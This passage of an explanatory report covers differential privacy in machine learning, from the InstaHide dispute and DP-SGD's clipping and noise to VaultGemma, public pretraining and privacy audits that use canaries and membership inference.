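The designers replied that they had never meant InstaHide to be as strong as the encryption that protects critical systems, and that hours of work on powerful computers was not yet a cost-effective attack. They also argued that the challenge was unusually demanding:

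- It gave the attacker 50 encodings of each photo. A developer could train on public images first and then use only about ten encodings of each private one. The designers reported 83% accuracy in a setup of this kind, and said the attackers had conceded that their method would probably fail there.
- It published the encodings themselves. In the use the designers considered more typical, several parties train a model together, and an outsider would see only the gradients that they share.
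- A person who only wants a prediction from a finished model would release a single encoding, which leaves the attacker nothing to group.

This is partly correct, because the attack does need many encodings, for much the same reason that an attacker can average away fresh noise when a firm answers one question 100 times. But differential privacy has a rule for how protection weakens with each release, and InstaHide had none. A hospital could have known that an attack designed for 50 encodings might not work on ten, but not whether ten were safe. Carlini objects that the designers lowered their claim only after he and his colleagues had broken the method. He also notes that InstaHide has no setting that would make it stronger, the way a longer key strengthens a cipher.

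Bell Labs gave InstaHide second place in its annual prize about a month after the attack. Carlini first wrote that the designers had not withdrawn their entry, then added a correction saying that the designers had told the judges about the attack and the judges made the award anyway.

Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) studied instance encoding, the general approach behind InstaHide, in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* They defined two kinds of attack, the weaker of which defeated InstaHide. They also proved that, for certain tasks, no encoding can resist the stronger kind and still allow useful training.

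The proof relies on the fact that an attacker can train on the encodings too. Suppose an attacker knows the hospital encoded one of two datasets. In the first, a certain shadow on a scan usually means cancer, and in the second it is usually harmless. The attacker trains a model on the encodings and runs it on a scan with the shadow. If the model is accurate, its prediction reveals which dataset the hospital used. If the encodings hid the difference, no model trained on them could be accurate.

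This example resembles Dwork's argument against Dalenius's goal, in which a useful release always tells people something. The example concerns a fact about the whole dataset, which a differentially private model could also reveal, so by itself it doesn't prove that every useful encoding exposes individual photos. Randomised response, for example, disguises each record with a known ε, but it reduces accuracy, a loss InstaHide was meant to avoid.

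### Is the protection worth the lost accuracy?

The most practical objection to worst-case privacy is that it reduces accuracy. A limit that holds for every possible record requires enough noise to hide the most influential one, even if the data contains no such record.

This objection has recently changed US policy on official statistics. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order known as DAO 216-26, took effect on 4 June and forbids the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to add random noise to any statistics they publish. They must instead use coarsening, such as rounding or merging categories, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says that noise had raised concerns about the figures' accuracy and trustworthiness, and that accuracy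 is now the top priority. It also says that the permitted methods can reduce the detail available for small areas and groups. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a post that other researchers co-signed, argues that the order serves political interests, bypassed legally required procedures and will produce less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. In one of the post's examples, the government publishes only the combined number of employees at a town's one brewery and one bottling company. Anyone who knows one firm's number can subtract it to get the other's. The order remains in force as of early December 2026. According to the Census State Data Centers (2026), the first American Community Survey results under the new policy came out on 29 October. The Census Bureau (2026) aims to release the survey's five-year estimates in January 2027 and plans to finish moving the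 survey to the permitted methods by 2029.

Coarsening also makes statistics less informative, so the order still involves a trade-off between accuracy and privacy. It changes which kind of information the public loses and removes the limit that ε put on what an outsider could learn about one person.

Critics in machine learning have made the objection more strongly. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) concluded that for complex tasks, settings that reduced accuracy only slightly provided little effective privacy, and that strong privacy made models useless. Developers who accepted this had a reason to prefer defences without a proof that kept the model accurate and resisted known attacks.

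Aerni and colleagues tested whether this preference was justified. They noticed that researchers usually compared such defences with much less accurate versions of DP-SGD, either because these left out later improvements or because they used enough noise for a meaningful guarantee. A developer willing to give up the guarantee could also run DP-SGD with very little noise. Aerni and colleagues tuned this low-noise version to be about as accurate as the five defences on CIFAR-10, and found that it leaked less about the most vulnerable records than any of them.

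The proven ε in that experiment was too large to give a meaningful guarantee. DP-SGD may therefore still be the best available defence for a developer who cannot accept the noise that a strong guarantee requires, but the evidence that it works then comes only from the attacks researchers have tried so far, as it does for the other five defences.

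## How can training limit each record's influence, and at what cost?

DP-SGD leaked less than the five methods it was compared with, even with very little noise. With more noise, it also has a meaningful proof of privacy, because it limits each record's influence at every step of training. A simpler approach would be to treat the model like the firm's average salary, by training it as usual, calculating how far one record can move the finished weights, and adding enough noise to hide that movement.

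The plan fails because nobody has a useful limit on that movement for deep networks in general. In the regression example, one large record moved the slope from 1 to 0. A larger one would have moved it further, so the sensitivity is infinite unless something caps the values. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues point out in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) that noise chosen for the worst case would make the model useless.

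Even a known limit on a record's influence would not help much. To give an ε of about 1 with δ = 0.00001, the Gaussian noise added independently to each weight must have a standard deviation of about 4.8 times the sensitivity. In a model with 124 million weights, this noise would move the weights about 54,000 times as far as the record could. Speck and Shepard's swapped row moved the weights almost half as far as a new seed did, so noise on this scale would erase everything the model had learned.

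### One step of DP-SGD

Abadi and colleagues instead limited each record's influence on the gradient. The developer chooses a clipping limit $C$, a noise multiplier σ, a batch size $B$ and a number of steps. Each step then works as follows:

1. Put each of the $N$ records in the batch independently with probability $q = B/N$, so that the batch contains about $B$ records.
2. Compute the gradient of each record separately.
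3. Shrink any gradient longer than $C$ to length $C$, keeping its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry, and divide by $B$.
5. Move the weights a small step in the opposite direction.
6. Update the running total of ε and δ.

If $g_x$ is the gradient of record $x$ and η is the step size, the new weights are

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{x \in \text{batch}} \frac{g_x}{\max(1, \|g_x\|/C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

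Adding or removing a record changes the clipped sum by at most $C$, whatever the record contains, so the sum has a known sensitivity even though the finished weights do not. Updating the weights with the noisy sum is post-processing, so the guarantee covers even an attacker who sees the weights after every step.

### Clipping the outlier

The regression example had a million ordinary records with $x$ = 1 and $y$ = 1, and an outlier with $x$ = 1,000 and $y$ = −1,000. If the loss is half the squared error, a record's gradient is $(wx - y)x$. At a slope of 1 this is zero for every ordinary record, but for the outlier it is

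$$(1{,}000 + 1{,}000) \times 1{,}000 = 2{,}000{,}000$$

Without clipping, the slope falls until the ordinary records pull back equally hard, which happens at 0. With $C$ = 1, the outlier's gradient counts only as 1, and the ordinary records balance it when

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times (1 - w) = 1$$

The slope settles at 0.999999, one millionth below 1. Clipping has limited the outlier to the tiny influence people expect from one record in a million.

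Developers often clip gradients in ordinary training too, but usually after averaging them. That would not work here, because at a slope of 1 the average consists entirely of the outlier's gradient, and shrinking it would not change its direction. DP-SGD has to clip each record's gradient before averaging, which takes extra computation. Clipping each record separately also rules out batch normalisation, a common technique that combines information from all the records in a batch.

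Clipping can also distort what the model learns. Suppose 90 patients each have a gradient of −1 for some weight and 10 unusual patients each have a gradient of 10. The average is 0.1. Clipping with $C$ = 1 reduces each unusual patient's gradient to 1, so the average becomes −0.8 and training moves the weight in the wrong direction.

### Why clipping needs noise

A model trained with clipping but no noise still leaks information about individual records. An attacker who knows the million ordinary records can calculate that the slope would be exactly 1 without the outlier, so a slope of 0.999999 reveals that the outlier was in the data. Alice's unique diagnosis code causes the same problem in the hospital's model. Clipping makes the code's weight move more slowly, but any movement reveals that she was a patient. DP-SGD adds noise to every weight, so the weights for codes that no patient has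 move as well.

Suppose each step of the regression uses all the records and σ = 5. The outlier shifts the sum of the gradients by 1 in one step, while the noise typically shifts it by about 5, so an attacker learns little from the result. The noise changes the average gradient by about 5 millionths, and the slope stays close to 1. But an attacker who sees 100 such steps can average the noise down to 0.5, and the outlier's steady shift of 1 stands out again. The developer has to raise σ to 50 to protect the outlier as well over 100 steps as over one.

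### Sampling and accounting

Random sampling reduces the noise that training needs. Suppose the noise in one step gives ε = 1 to the records in the batch, and each record has a 1% chance of being there. The step ignores Alice's record 99% of the time, and in the remaining 1% her record can make an output at most 2.718 times as probable. Overall, it can raise the output's probability by a factor of at most

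$$0.99 + 0.01 \times 2.718 = 1.017$$

The step's ε is therefore only about 0.017, provided the attacker cannot find out which records were in the batch. Abadi and colleagues' proof assumes that each record is selected independently. They explain that, in practice, training shuffles the records and splits them into batches because this is faster, so the proof covers a slightly different procedure from the one that runs.

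Adding up the privacy loss from all the steps is called privacy accounting, and the result depends heavily on the method. Abadi and colleagues consider 10,000 steps with 1% sampling, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001. Advanced composition gives a total ε of 9.34, which would let a suspicion of 1% rise to 99%. With their own method, the moments accountant, they prove an ε of 1.26 for the same training, which would let the suspicion rise only to 3.4%.

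The difference comes from how each method describes a step's privacy loss, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable the record makes the step's output. This loss varies at random from step to step. Advanced composition reduces each step to one ε and one δ before combining them, which discards most of the information about this variation. The moments accountant keeps a fuller description of each step's loss, adds up these descriptions, and converts the total to ε and δ only at the end.

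Newer accountants are close to exact. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* that switching to a tighter accountant can make a method look better even when the training hasn't changed. They ask researchers to report which accountant they used.

### Why private training needs enormous batches

Dividing by the batch size shrinks the noise in the average gradient. A larger batch is also more likely to contain Alice's record, so σ has to rise, but it rises more slowly than the batch size. Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor (2026), in *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale*, measured both the gradient and the noise during the first pass through CIFAR-10 at ε = 4:

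| Photos per batch | σ | Length of the clipped average gradient | Length of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 5.71 |
| 1,024 | 1.38 | 0.57 | 2.23 |
| 4,096 | 2.49 | 1.76 | 1.01 |

The noise was 17 times as long as the gradient with 256 photos per batch, but shorter than the gradient with 4,096. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes and fewer photos of each, the gradient was only a fifth as long as the noise even with 4,096 photos per batch.

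Developers can clean up a noisy gradient without weakening the privacy guarantee, because this is post-processing. *DiSK* (2024) combines each noisy gradient with estimates from earlier steps, which raised accuracy on ImageNet from 33.56% to 36.89% at ε = 8. Shanmugam and colleagues use the fact that most of a gradient lies in a few directions, while the noise spreads over every direction. Their method keeps the directions in the noisy gradient but makes them all equally strong. On CIFAR-10 this began to help at roughly 1,000 photos per batch. With much smaller batches it can do harm, because it strengthens directions that consist almost entirely of noise.

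### What image classifiers lose

Private image classifiers trained from random weights remain far less accurate than ordinary ones. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) reports 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and 56.4% at ε = 1. Non-private classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 alone reach about 99%.

The gap is wider on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The best private accuracy in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022; since revised) is 39.39%, compared with at least 86.7% without privacy. That private result uses ε = 8, which is a weak guarantee. *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) later reached 38.1%, close to the best private result, with a smaller network and much less tuning.

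A better score at the same ε does not always mean progress. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 82.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, but its method provides strictly weaker protection than DP-SGD.

Results on everyday photos are also a poor guide to results on the data that most need protection. Mokhtari and colleagues trained models to grade diabetic eye disease from the EyePACS collection of retinal photos, and scored them by AUC, on which guessing gets 50. Without public data, their best private network scored 63.7 at ε = 1 and 67.4 at ε = 8. The noise seems to lower this network's score only a little, since it scored 69.3 without privacy. But the best known model without privacy, which started from weights trained on public photos, scores 95.1. Techniques that raise accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not reliably help on medical images.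 Training on several altered copies of each image, for instance, generally helped with chest X-rays but not with eye photos.

### VaultGemma

Google's technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with a billion weights that the company trained entirely with DP-SGD. At release, it was the largest such model with public weights. Its ε is at most 2 and δ is at most $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$, or about one in nine billion. The unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

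Google trained the model on the same 13 trillion tokens of text as one of its ordinary models, Gemma 2. Each step used about 518,000 sequences, and the 100,000 steps processed about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes through the data. The batch had to be this large because training adds noise to the gradient for each of a billion weights, with a noise multiplier of 0.61. The combined noise is about 19,000 times the clipping limit, which is the maximum length of one sequence's gradient after clipping. Dividing by the batch size reduces the noise to about 4% of the limit. With the 256 rows per step that Speck and Shepard used, it would be 76 times the limit.

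Google compared VaultGemma with an ordinary model of the same size and with a version of GPT-2 from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The report puts the gap at roughly five years of progress. Differential privacy may not explain all of it, because Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe. VaultGemma was less accurate but reproduced none of the about a million training passages that Google tested, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced some.

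In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that private training can make a model's writing less factually accurate, which multiple-choice tests can miss. They had models write encyclopedia articles and used another language model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, an average of 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct. A Gemma 2 model trained on the same mixture of data scored 50.3%, though it had twice as many weights. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though its training data predated the articles. The automatic checker's judgments often differed from those of human annotators, but both showed more unsupported claims after private fine-tuning than after ordinary fine-tuning.

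Ramesh and colleagues then taught a small GPT-2 model 30 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional place. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below, even 60 times was not enough. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a model that reliably learns a fact from one record reveals that record. But these thresholds come from a small experiment. With far more data and larger batches, the same ε would require less noise in the average gradient, and a model might need fewer repetitions.

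### Why private language models are small

Making a private model larger does not necessarily make it better. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights at 18 levels of noise, and used the results to predict how best to use a given amount of computation. They predict that with $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations and data from 100 million people, the best private model would have about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion for a model trained without privacy.

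Noise is a simple explanation for part of this difference. A model with four times as many weights gets a noise vector twice as long, but each record's clipped gradient still cannot be longer than $C$.

More computing power also stops helping at some point. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues found little benefit beyond about $10^{20}$ operations and a model of 114 million weights. To improve the model further, the developer has to collect data from more people or accept a larger ε. The researchers estimate that training a model with a billion weights optimally might require data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and $10^{23}$ operations. Scaling laws for ordinary training suggest that about 2 billion examples would be enough for a model twenty times as large.

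### What counts as one record in a deployed model

VaultGemma has a billion weights and an ε of only 2, but that ε applies to each sequence of training text rather than to each person. Its 13 trillion training tokens make about 13 billion sequences, more than the number of people in the world. McKenna and colleagues assume in their estimates that each person contributes one sequence, and they warn that developers who train on user data may need a guarantee for each user.

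The difference matters for anyone whose text appears in more than one sequence. Google packed short documents together and split long ones across several sequences. It also sampled some documents up to seven times, and counted repeated sequences as separate records. If a short document appears in seven sequences, the rule for groups of records weakens its guarantee to ε = 14 and δ of about 0.0009. For text spread over eleven sequences, such as a report of 11,000 tokens or one person's eleven blog posts, the bound on δ exceeds 1, so the rule gives no guarantee, although the text may leak much less than the bound allows.

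With a user-level guarantee, everything from one person counts as a single record. DP-SGD samples people instead of sequences, combines the gradients from all of a person's text, and clips the result to $C$. Deleting everything Alice wrote changes the sum of the clipped gradients by at most $C$, whether she wrote one message or a thousand. The developer needs to know who wrote each text, which is often impossible for web pages. The dataset also has fewer records, so the same ε generally requires more noise in the average gradient. The guarantee doesn't cover what Alice's friends wrote about her.

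Medical images raise the same problem. CheXpert, one of the collections that Mokhtari and colleagues used, has 224,316 chest X-rays from 64,540 patients, or about 3.5 per patient. A guarantee for each image is therefore much weaker for a patient with several images.

### The dispute over public pretraining

Developers can avoid much of the loss in accuracy by first training on public data without noise, then using DP-SGD only to fine-tune the model on sensitive records. For example, a company that wants a model to learn from its users' chats can first teach it grammar from public text, since grammar isn't private. On ImageNet, pretraining on 4 billion web images raised accuracy to 86.8% at ε = 1. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023), a review of the field, notes that some researchers have fine-tuned language models with differential privacy with only modest losses.

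Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini object to calling such models private. They describe an imaginary company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages at ε = 0.1. A user called Peter W. types "The phone number of Peter W. is:" and the model completes it correctly, then adds his address. The company can truthfully reply that its guarantee covers only the messages, and that GPT-2 learned the number from a document Peter had sent to the government. The real GPT-2 did memorise these details. It also learned from a long chat between people who never chose to publish it and probably did not know that anyone had recorded it.

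Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini argue that a developer can cause harm by training on information that is already online, because the model can spread it to people who would never have found the original page. They compare this to doxxing, in which someone gathers a person's scattered details and publishes them in one place. They also doubt that it would be enough for companies to explain more clearly which data the guarantee covers, because people already struggle to understand differential privacy when it covers all the data.

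They also question whether the gains in accuracy would carry over to sensitive data. Researchers often pretrain on ImageNet and fine-tune on CIFAR-10, but ImageNet includes every class in CIFAR-10. OpenAI's CLIP model classified 96.2% of CIFAR-10 photos correctly without training on any of them, which amounts to ε = 0 for that dataset. When Mokhtari and colleagues tried a larger model of this type on eye photos, it scored 50.7, about the same as guessing. Cyffers argues that such pretraining makes both ε and accuracy look better than they are, and that any private data that also appear in the public set should count towards ε.

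Newer evidence suggests that public pretraining can help with medical images. In Mokhtari and colleagues' tests on eye photos at ε = 8, one network scored 57.7 starting from random weights and 80.8 starting from weights trained on ImageNet. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) compared starting points on five collections of chest X-rays at an ε of at most 1. Networks scored between 50 and 53 starting from random weights and between 59 and 75 starting from ImageNet weights. Random starting weights also did badly on two of the collections without any privacy, so the noise was not the only reason for the gap. The benefit also depends on the task. At ε = 1 on CheXpert, a simple classifier with hand-designed image filters and no public data did better than similar classifiers on top of pretrained networks.

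These results weaken the objection about accuracy but not the one about privacy. With public pretraining, a hospital can train a useful model and give its patients a strong privacy guarantee, but people like Peter get no guarantee.

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini add that the largest pretrained models run only on remote servers. Such a model might protect the patients in its training data, but a doctor who uses it has to send the next patient's details to another company. A smaller model could run on the hospital's own computers, but it might need a larger ε to be as accurate.

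VaultGemma is an alternative to models pretrained without differential privacy. A hospital that fine-tunes it with DP-SGD can state one ε for the web text and another for its patients' records, and add the two for any record that appears in both. But the hospital would have to start from a model that has learned far less than an ordinary one of the same size.

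## How far is the proven bound from the leakage that attacks find?

VaultGemma's ε of 2 is a proven upper limit on how much its training procedure leaks, and the actual leakage may be much lower. The procedure's true ε is the smallest value for which the definition of differential privacy holds. Nobody knows how to calculate this for a deep network, so researchers can only bound it. Proofs give an upper limit, and attacks give a lower one, because an attacker who can reliably tell two neighbouring datasets apart has shown that ε is not small. A privacy audit is an experiment that looks for this lower limit.

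### From error rates to a lower limit

The calculation reverses the limit that ε and δ place on an attacker's error rates. If TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates of a membership inference attack on one record, then

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) also calculates the matching limit from true and false negatives, and uses whichever is larger.

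Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited a variant of DP-SGD called backpropagation clipping. Its designers had reported 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits at ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001, far better than any earlier method. The auditors took one digit, gave it a wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in the corner, and trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without. Their attack said "in" whenever a model's loss on that digit was below 2.64. It was right about 4,922 of the models trained with the digit and wrong about 174 of the others. At that false positive rate, an ε of 0.21 would allow only about 216 correct answers. The measured rates give

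$$\ln\frac{0.04922 - 0.00001}{0.00174} = 3.34$$

Some of this could be luck. If an attack outputs "in" only once and is right, its false positive rate is zero and the formula gives an infinite ε. Auditors therefore replace each measured rate with the least favourable plausible value, using the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method for proportions. In this audit, the true positive rate was almost certainly above 4.491% and the false positive rate below 0.274%, which lowers the result to 2.79. The probability of getting such a result by chance alone is less than one in ten billion. Tramèr and colleagues also chose the digit and the threshold using separate models, which they then discarded, because choosing the best of many attacks on the same models would have inflated the result.

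The need for statistical confidence also limits how large an ε an audit can show. With 1,000 models of each kind, even an attack that made no mistakes could show only that ε is at least about 5.6 at 95% confidence, because an attack with a true false positive rate of 0.37% could also produce no false positives in 1,000 trials.

### When the lower limit is above the upper one

A lower limit of 2.79 and an upper limit of 0.21 can't both be right. Tramèr and colleagues traced the contradiction to a mistake in the code. Training averages the loss over a batch, which divides each record's gradient by the batch size, here 4,096. The code clipped the gradients after this division but set the noise as if clipping came before it, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. The designers accepted the finding and began correcting the noise, but the correction makes the model much less accurate.

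The only sign of the mistake in the finished models would have been, perhaps, their surprisingly high accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two other implementations with very similar errors. They estimated that training 1,000 models, which would take about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) audits the software libraries that many developers rely on for differential privacy.

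Even if the altered digit had not exposed the error, that would not have confirmed the guarantee, because another record might have exposed the error.

### Canaries that a language model remembers

Nobody can train a large language model 200,000 times, so in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) used a method that needs only one training run. They wrote 1,000 canaries, added a random half of them to the training data, and had an attacker make 100 guesses about which ones the model had trained on. Each canary had the same chance of inclusion, so one run with many canaries could replace many runs with one canary each.

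Each canary was some text followed by a secret, usually a single token. Earlier auditors picked the secret at random. Panda and colleagues picked tokens that were rare in the training data, or added new tokens to the model's vocabulary that appeared only in canaries. Like Alice's unique diagnosis code, such a token gets almost no training from other records, so the canary's effect on it is easier to detect. They tested the attack on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, which they fine-tuned without differential privacy. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack detected 49.6% of the new canaries, compared with 4.2% of canaries with random secrets.

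They then fine-tuned GPT-2 with DP-SGD at a proven ε of 4. The attacker saw only the probabilities that the finished model gave to each token. Averaged over two datasets and two ways of fine-tuning, the lower limits on ε were:

| Secret in the canary | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| New token | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Rare pair of tokens | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Rare token | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Token that the model finds unlikely | 0.23 | 0.14 |
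| Random token | 0.09 | 0 |

An auditor who used only random tokens would have concluded that the model leaked practically nothing. The best canaries showed an ε of about 1, a quarter of the proven limit, but the true ε could be higher. Even if all 100 guesses had been right, the method could have shown an ε of no more than 2.99 at 99% confidence. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) cites evidence that for some algorithms, audits with a single run fall short of the true ε however many canaries they use.

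The result also depended on repetition. The model trained on each canary about 100 times. When Panda and colleagues cut this to about once, the audit found no leakage.

### Audits in 2026

More recent audits have also found large gaps. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated an ε of 0.086 for a language model with a billion weights and a proven ε of 5. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), Modi, Balaji and colleagues trained image classifiers at a proven ε of 10, using 200 models trained with a canary and 200 without. They found lower limits on ε between 0.47 and 3.46, depending on the dataset and the type of canary. These limits rely on statistical shortcuts that are common in the field and can make an audit look stronger than it is.

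Modi and colleagues then added a filter that dropped the five images with the largest gradients in each class on every pass through the data. The proven ε stayed at 10 and test accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but the audited ε fell to zero in four of six tests. They give two possible reasons: the filter may really make the model more private, or it may just remove the kind of canary that current audits depend on. They also tested attackers who could insert gradients directly. In one attack, the attacker inserted two groups of gradients that cancelled each other out, and the filter removed one group and exposed the other. The measured ε for the whole group rose from 4.43 without the filter to 27.26 with it.

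*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) found leakage that older audits would have missed. The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 on emails from the energy company Enron. For canaries, they had a language model write fake company emails with its randomness turned up, so the text was odd but still partly like an email.

They measured leakage by μ, which is defined by comparing the attacker's task with deciding whether a number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. They used DP-SGD with so little noise that the proven μ was about 13,000, which guarantees nothing in practice. Some of the new canaries gave a measured μ above 1.35, the point at which an attacker with a 25% false positive rate detects 75% of members. All the older kinds gave values below 1.35, so an auditor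 using them would have found no cause for concern.

The same experiment also supports using DP-SGD with a very weak guarantee. After the same number of training steps, adding a tiny amount of noise significantly reduced what the attack could detect, compared with clipping alone.

### Weak attacks or pessimistic proofs?

Better canaries raised the lower limit on leakage without any change to the training method, so weak attacks account for part of the gap. The gap is also smaller for stronger attackers. Modi and colleagues note that earlier audits came within about 30% of the proven ε when, for example, the attacker could insert gradients of its own choosing and watch every step of training.

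The usual proof for DP-SGD adds up the privacy loss from every step, as if the developer published the weights after each one. Most developers publish only the final weights, or only let people query the model. Suppose a record pushes a weight by 1 in each step that uses it, training uses it in about 25 of 2,500 steps, and every step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Someone who watches every step can look for 25 pushes, each twice the standard deviation of the noise. Someone who sees only the final weight has to detect a total push of 25 in noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2,500 = 25, which is much harder.

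Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, turned this idea into an estimate of ε. They assume that a record always pushes the weights in the same direction by the same amount, whatever the other records do. Under that assumption the calculation is exact, but real networks don't satisfy it, so for them the result is only a heuristic. They tested it by fine-tuning Gemma 2 on conversations with three batch sizes:

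| Records per batch | Proven ε | Heuristic ε | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The proven ε more than tripled, while the audited ε barely changed and the models predicted text about equally well. This is good evidence that much of the increase comes from assuming that the attacker sees every step. That assumption doesn't explain why the audits found an ε of only 2 when the heuristic allows 6.

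Dropping the assumption that the attacker sees every training step is not enough by itself to prove a tighter bound. Steinke and colleagues built an artificial dataset and model in which the final weights store a trace of every step, so an attacker who saw only those weights could learn as much as the usual proof allows. Theorists have proved tighter bounds for the final weights, but only under strong conditions on the loss, such as convexity, that deep networks do not meet.

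Other records can also hide a record's influence. When Steinke and colleagues planted a gradient in a dataset where all other gradients were zero, the audited ε came close to the heuristic. When the other records were real photos, the same kind of attack gave a much lower ε. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) found a similar gap for counterfactual memorisation. Across 240 private image classifiers with ε between 1 and 50, memorisation of the 500 most memorised images rose with ε but stayed far below its theoretical limit.

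### A separate limit for each record

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023) proved in *Gradients Look Alike* that ordinary records can have much stronger protection than the general limit suggests. To see why, suppose 1,000 patients have exactly the same gradient, and each has a 1% chance of being in a batch. A batch contains about ten of them, give or take three. If Alice joins as the 1,001st, the average rises from 10 to 10.01, so even without added noise an attacker would learn almost nothing from one step. If no other patient has a gradient like hers, the number goes from 0 to 1 whenever the batch includes her, and only the noise can hide that change.

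Thudi and colleagues calculated upper limits on leakage for individual records in specific datasets. They retrained each model several times to estimate a record's average leakage at each training step. On standard image datasets, many records had a lower ε than the general limit, and for some it was more than ten times lower. Images the model classified correctly tended to be better protected than those it got wrong.

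So weak attacks cannot fully explain the gap. If Alice's own ε is small, no attack that sees only the result of training can reliably tell whether her record was included. A small ε for a record can also show that the model has not memorised it. It may let a hospital leave a model unchanged after a deletion request, because retraining without the record would produce nearly the same range of models.

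But the limit holds only for that pair of datasets. If the 1,000 similar patients withdraw their files, Alice loses her protection, just as removing exposed records made others vulnerable in experiments by Carlini and colleagues. An attacker who can change the other records could weaken her protection deliberately. The hospital can't promise Alice a particular ε before she joins, because it depends on everyone else's files. Publishing her ε would reveal something about those files, since a high value would show that she is unusual. And if the hospital used less noise because most patients had a low ε, it would reduce protection for the few with a high ε, who need it most.

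### The same ε can hide different amounts of leakage

Two models with the same ε and δ can also leak very different amounts. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, kept these values and the training data fixed while fine-tuning language models with different batch sizes, numbers of steps and learning rates (step sizes). They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement in prediction. One dataset contained profiles of invented authors, and the secret was the genre each author wrote in. At ε = 8, some versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights revealed more than 80% of the genres, while others revealed very few.

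The learning rate had the strongest effect, although the standard calculation of ε doesn't include it. The learning rate multiplies the gradient after training adds noise, so raising it is post-processing. This cannot weaken the guarantee, but it can make the model learn more from each record. Panda and colleagues saw a similar effect without differential privacy. Raising the learning rate for a small Llama model from 0.00002 to 0.00005 increased the share of canaries they detected from 28.2% to 54.6%.

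The guarantee at ε = 8 is loose enough to allow both outcomes. The dataset also contained several paraphrases of each profile, while the guarantee covered only one record at a time. But these outcomes are a problem for anyone who wants to use ε as a safety standard. A regulator could test one model at ε = 8 and find its leakage acceptable, yet another model with the same or a smaller ε could reveal far more.

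An audit may not identify the leakier model. Hu and colleagues audited their models with Panda and colleagues' method and found a correlation of only −0.13 between the audited ε and the amount of secret text the models had memorised. They could not tell whether the audits were too weak or whether even the true ε is only weakly related to this kind of memorisation.

### Is a large ε worth having?

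In *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, Desfontaines considers a hospital that wants to publish a model that predicts how long patients will stay, but the model is useful only at ε = 42. Better accounting might lower this to 21 without changing the training. A closer analysis might then show that each visit has an ε of 7 and each diagnosis an ε of 2, and that three quarters of the patients came only once. The hospital could also run attacks to see what a realistic outsider would learn.

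If the remaining ε is still high, Desfontaines would usually accept it, because the hospital would otherwise probably use a method with no provable limit on leakage. He writes, "I'd rather have a large privacy budget than an infinite one!" He points out that differential privacy has resisted practical attacks surprisingly well even at large ε, although the evidence is limited and researchers do not fully understand why. Differential privacy is also easier to repair after a successful attack, because the hospital can lower ε until the guarantee becomes meaningful. With k-anonymity, raising the group size from 20 to 30 would not stop an attacker who compares two releases.

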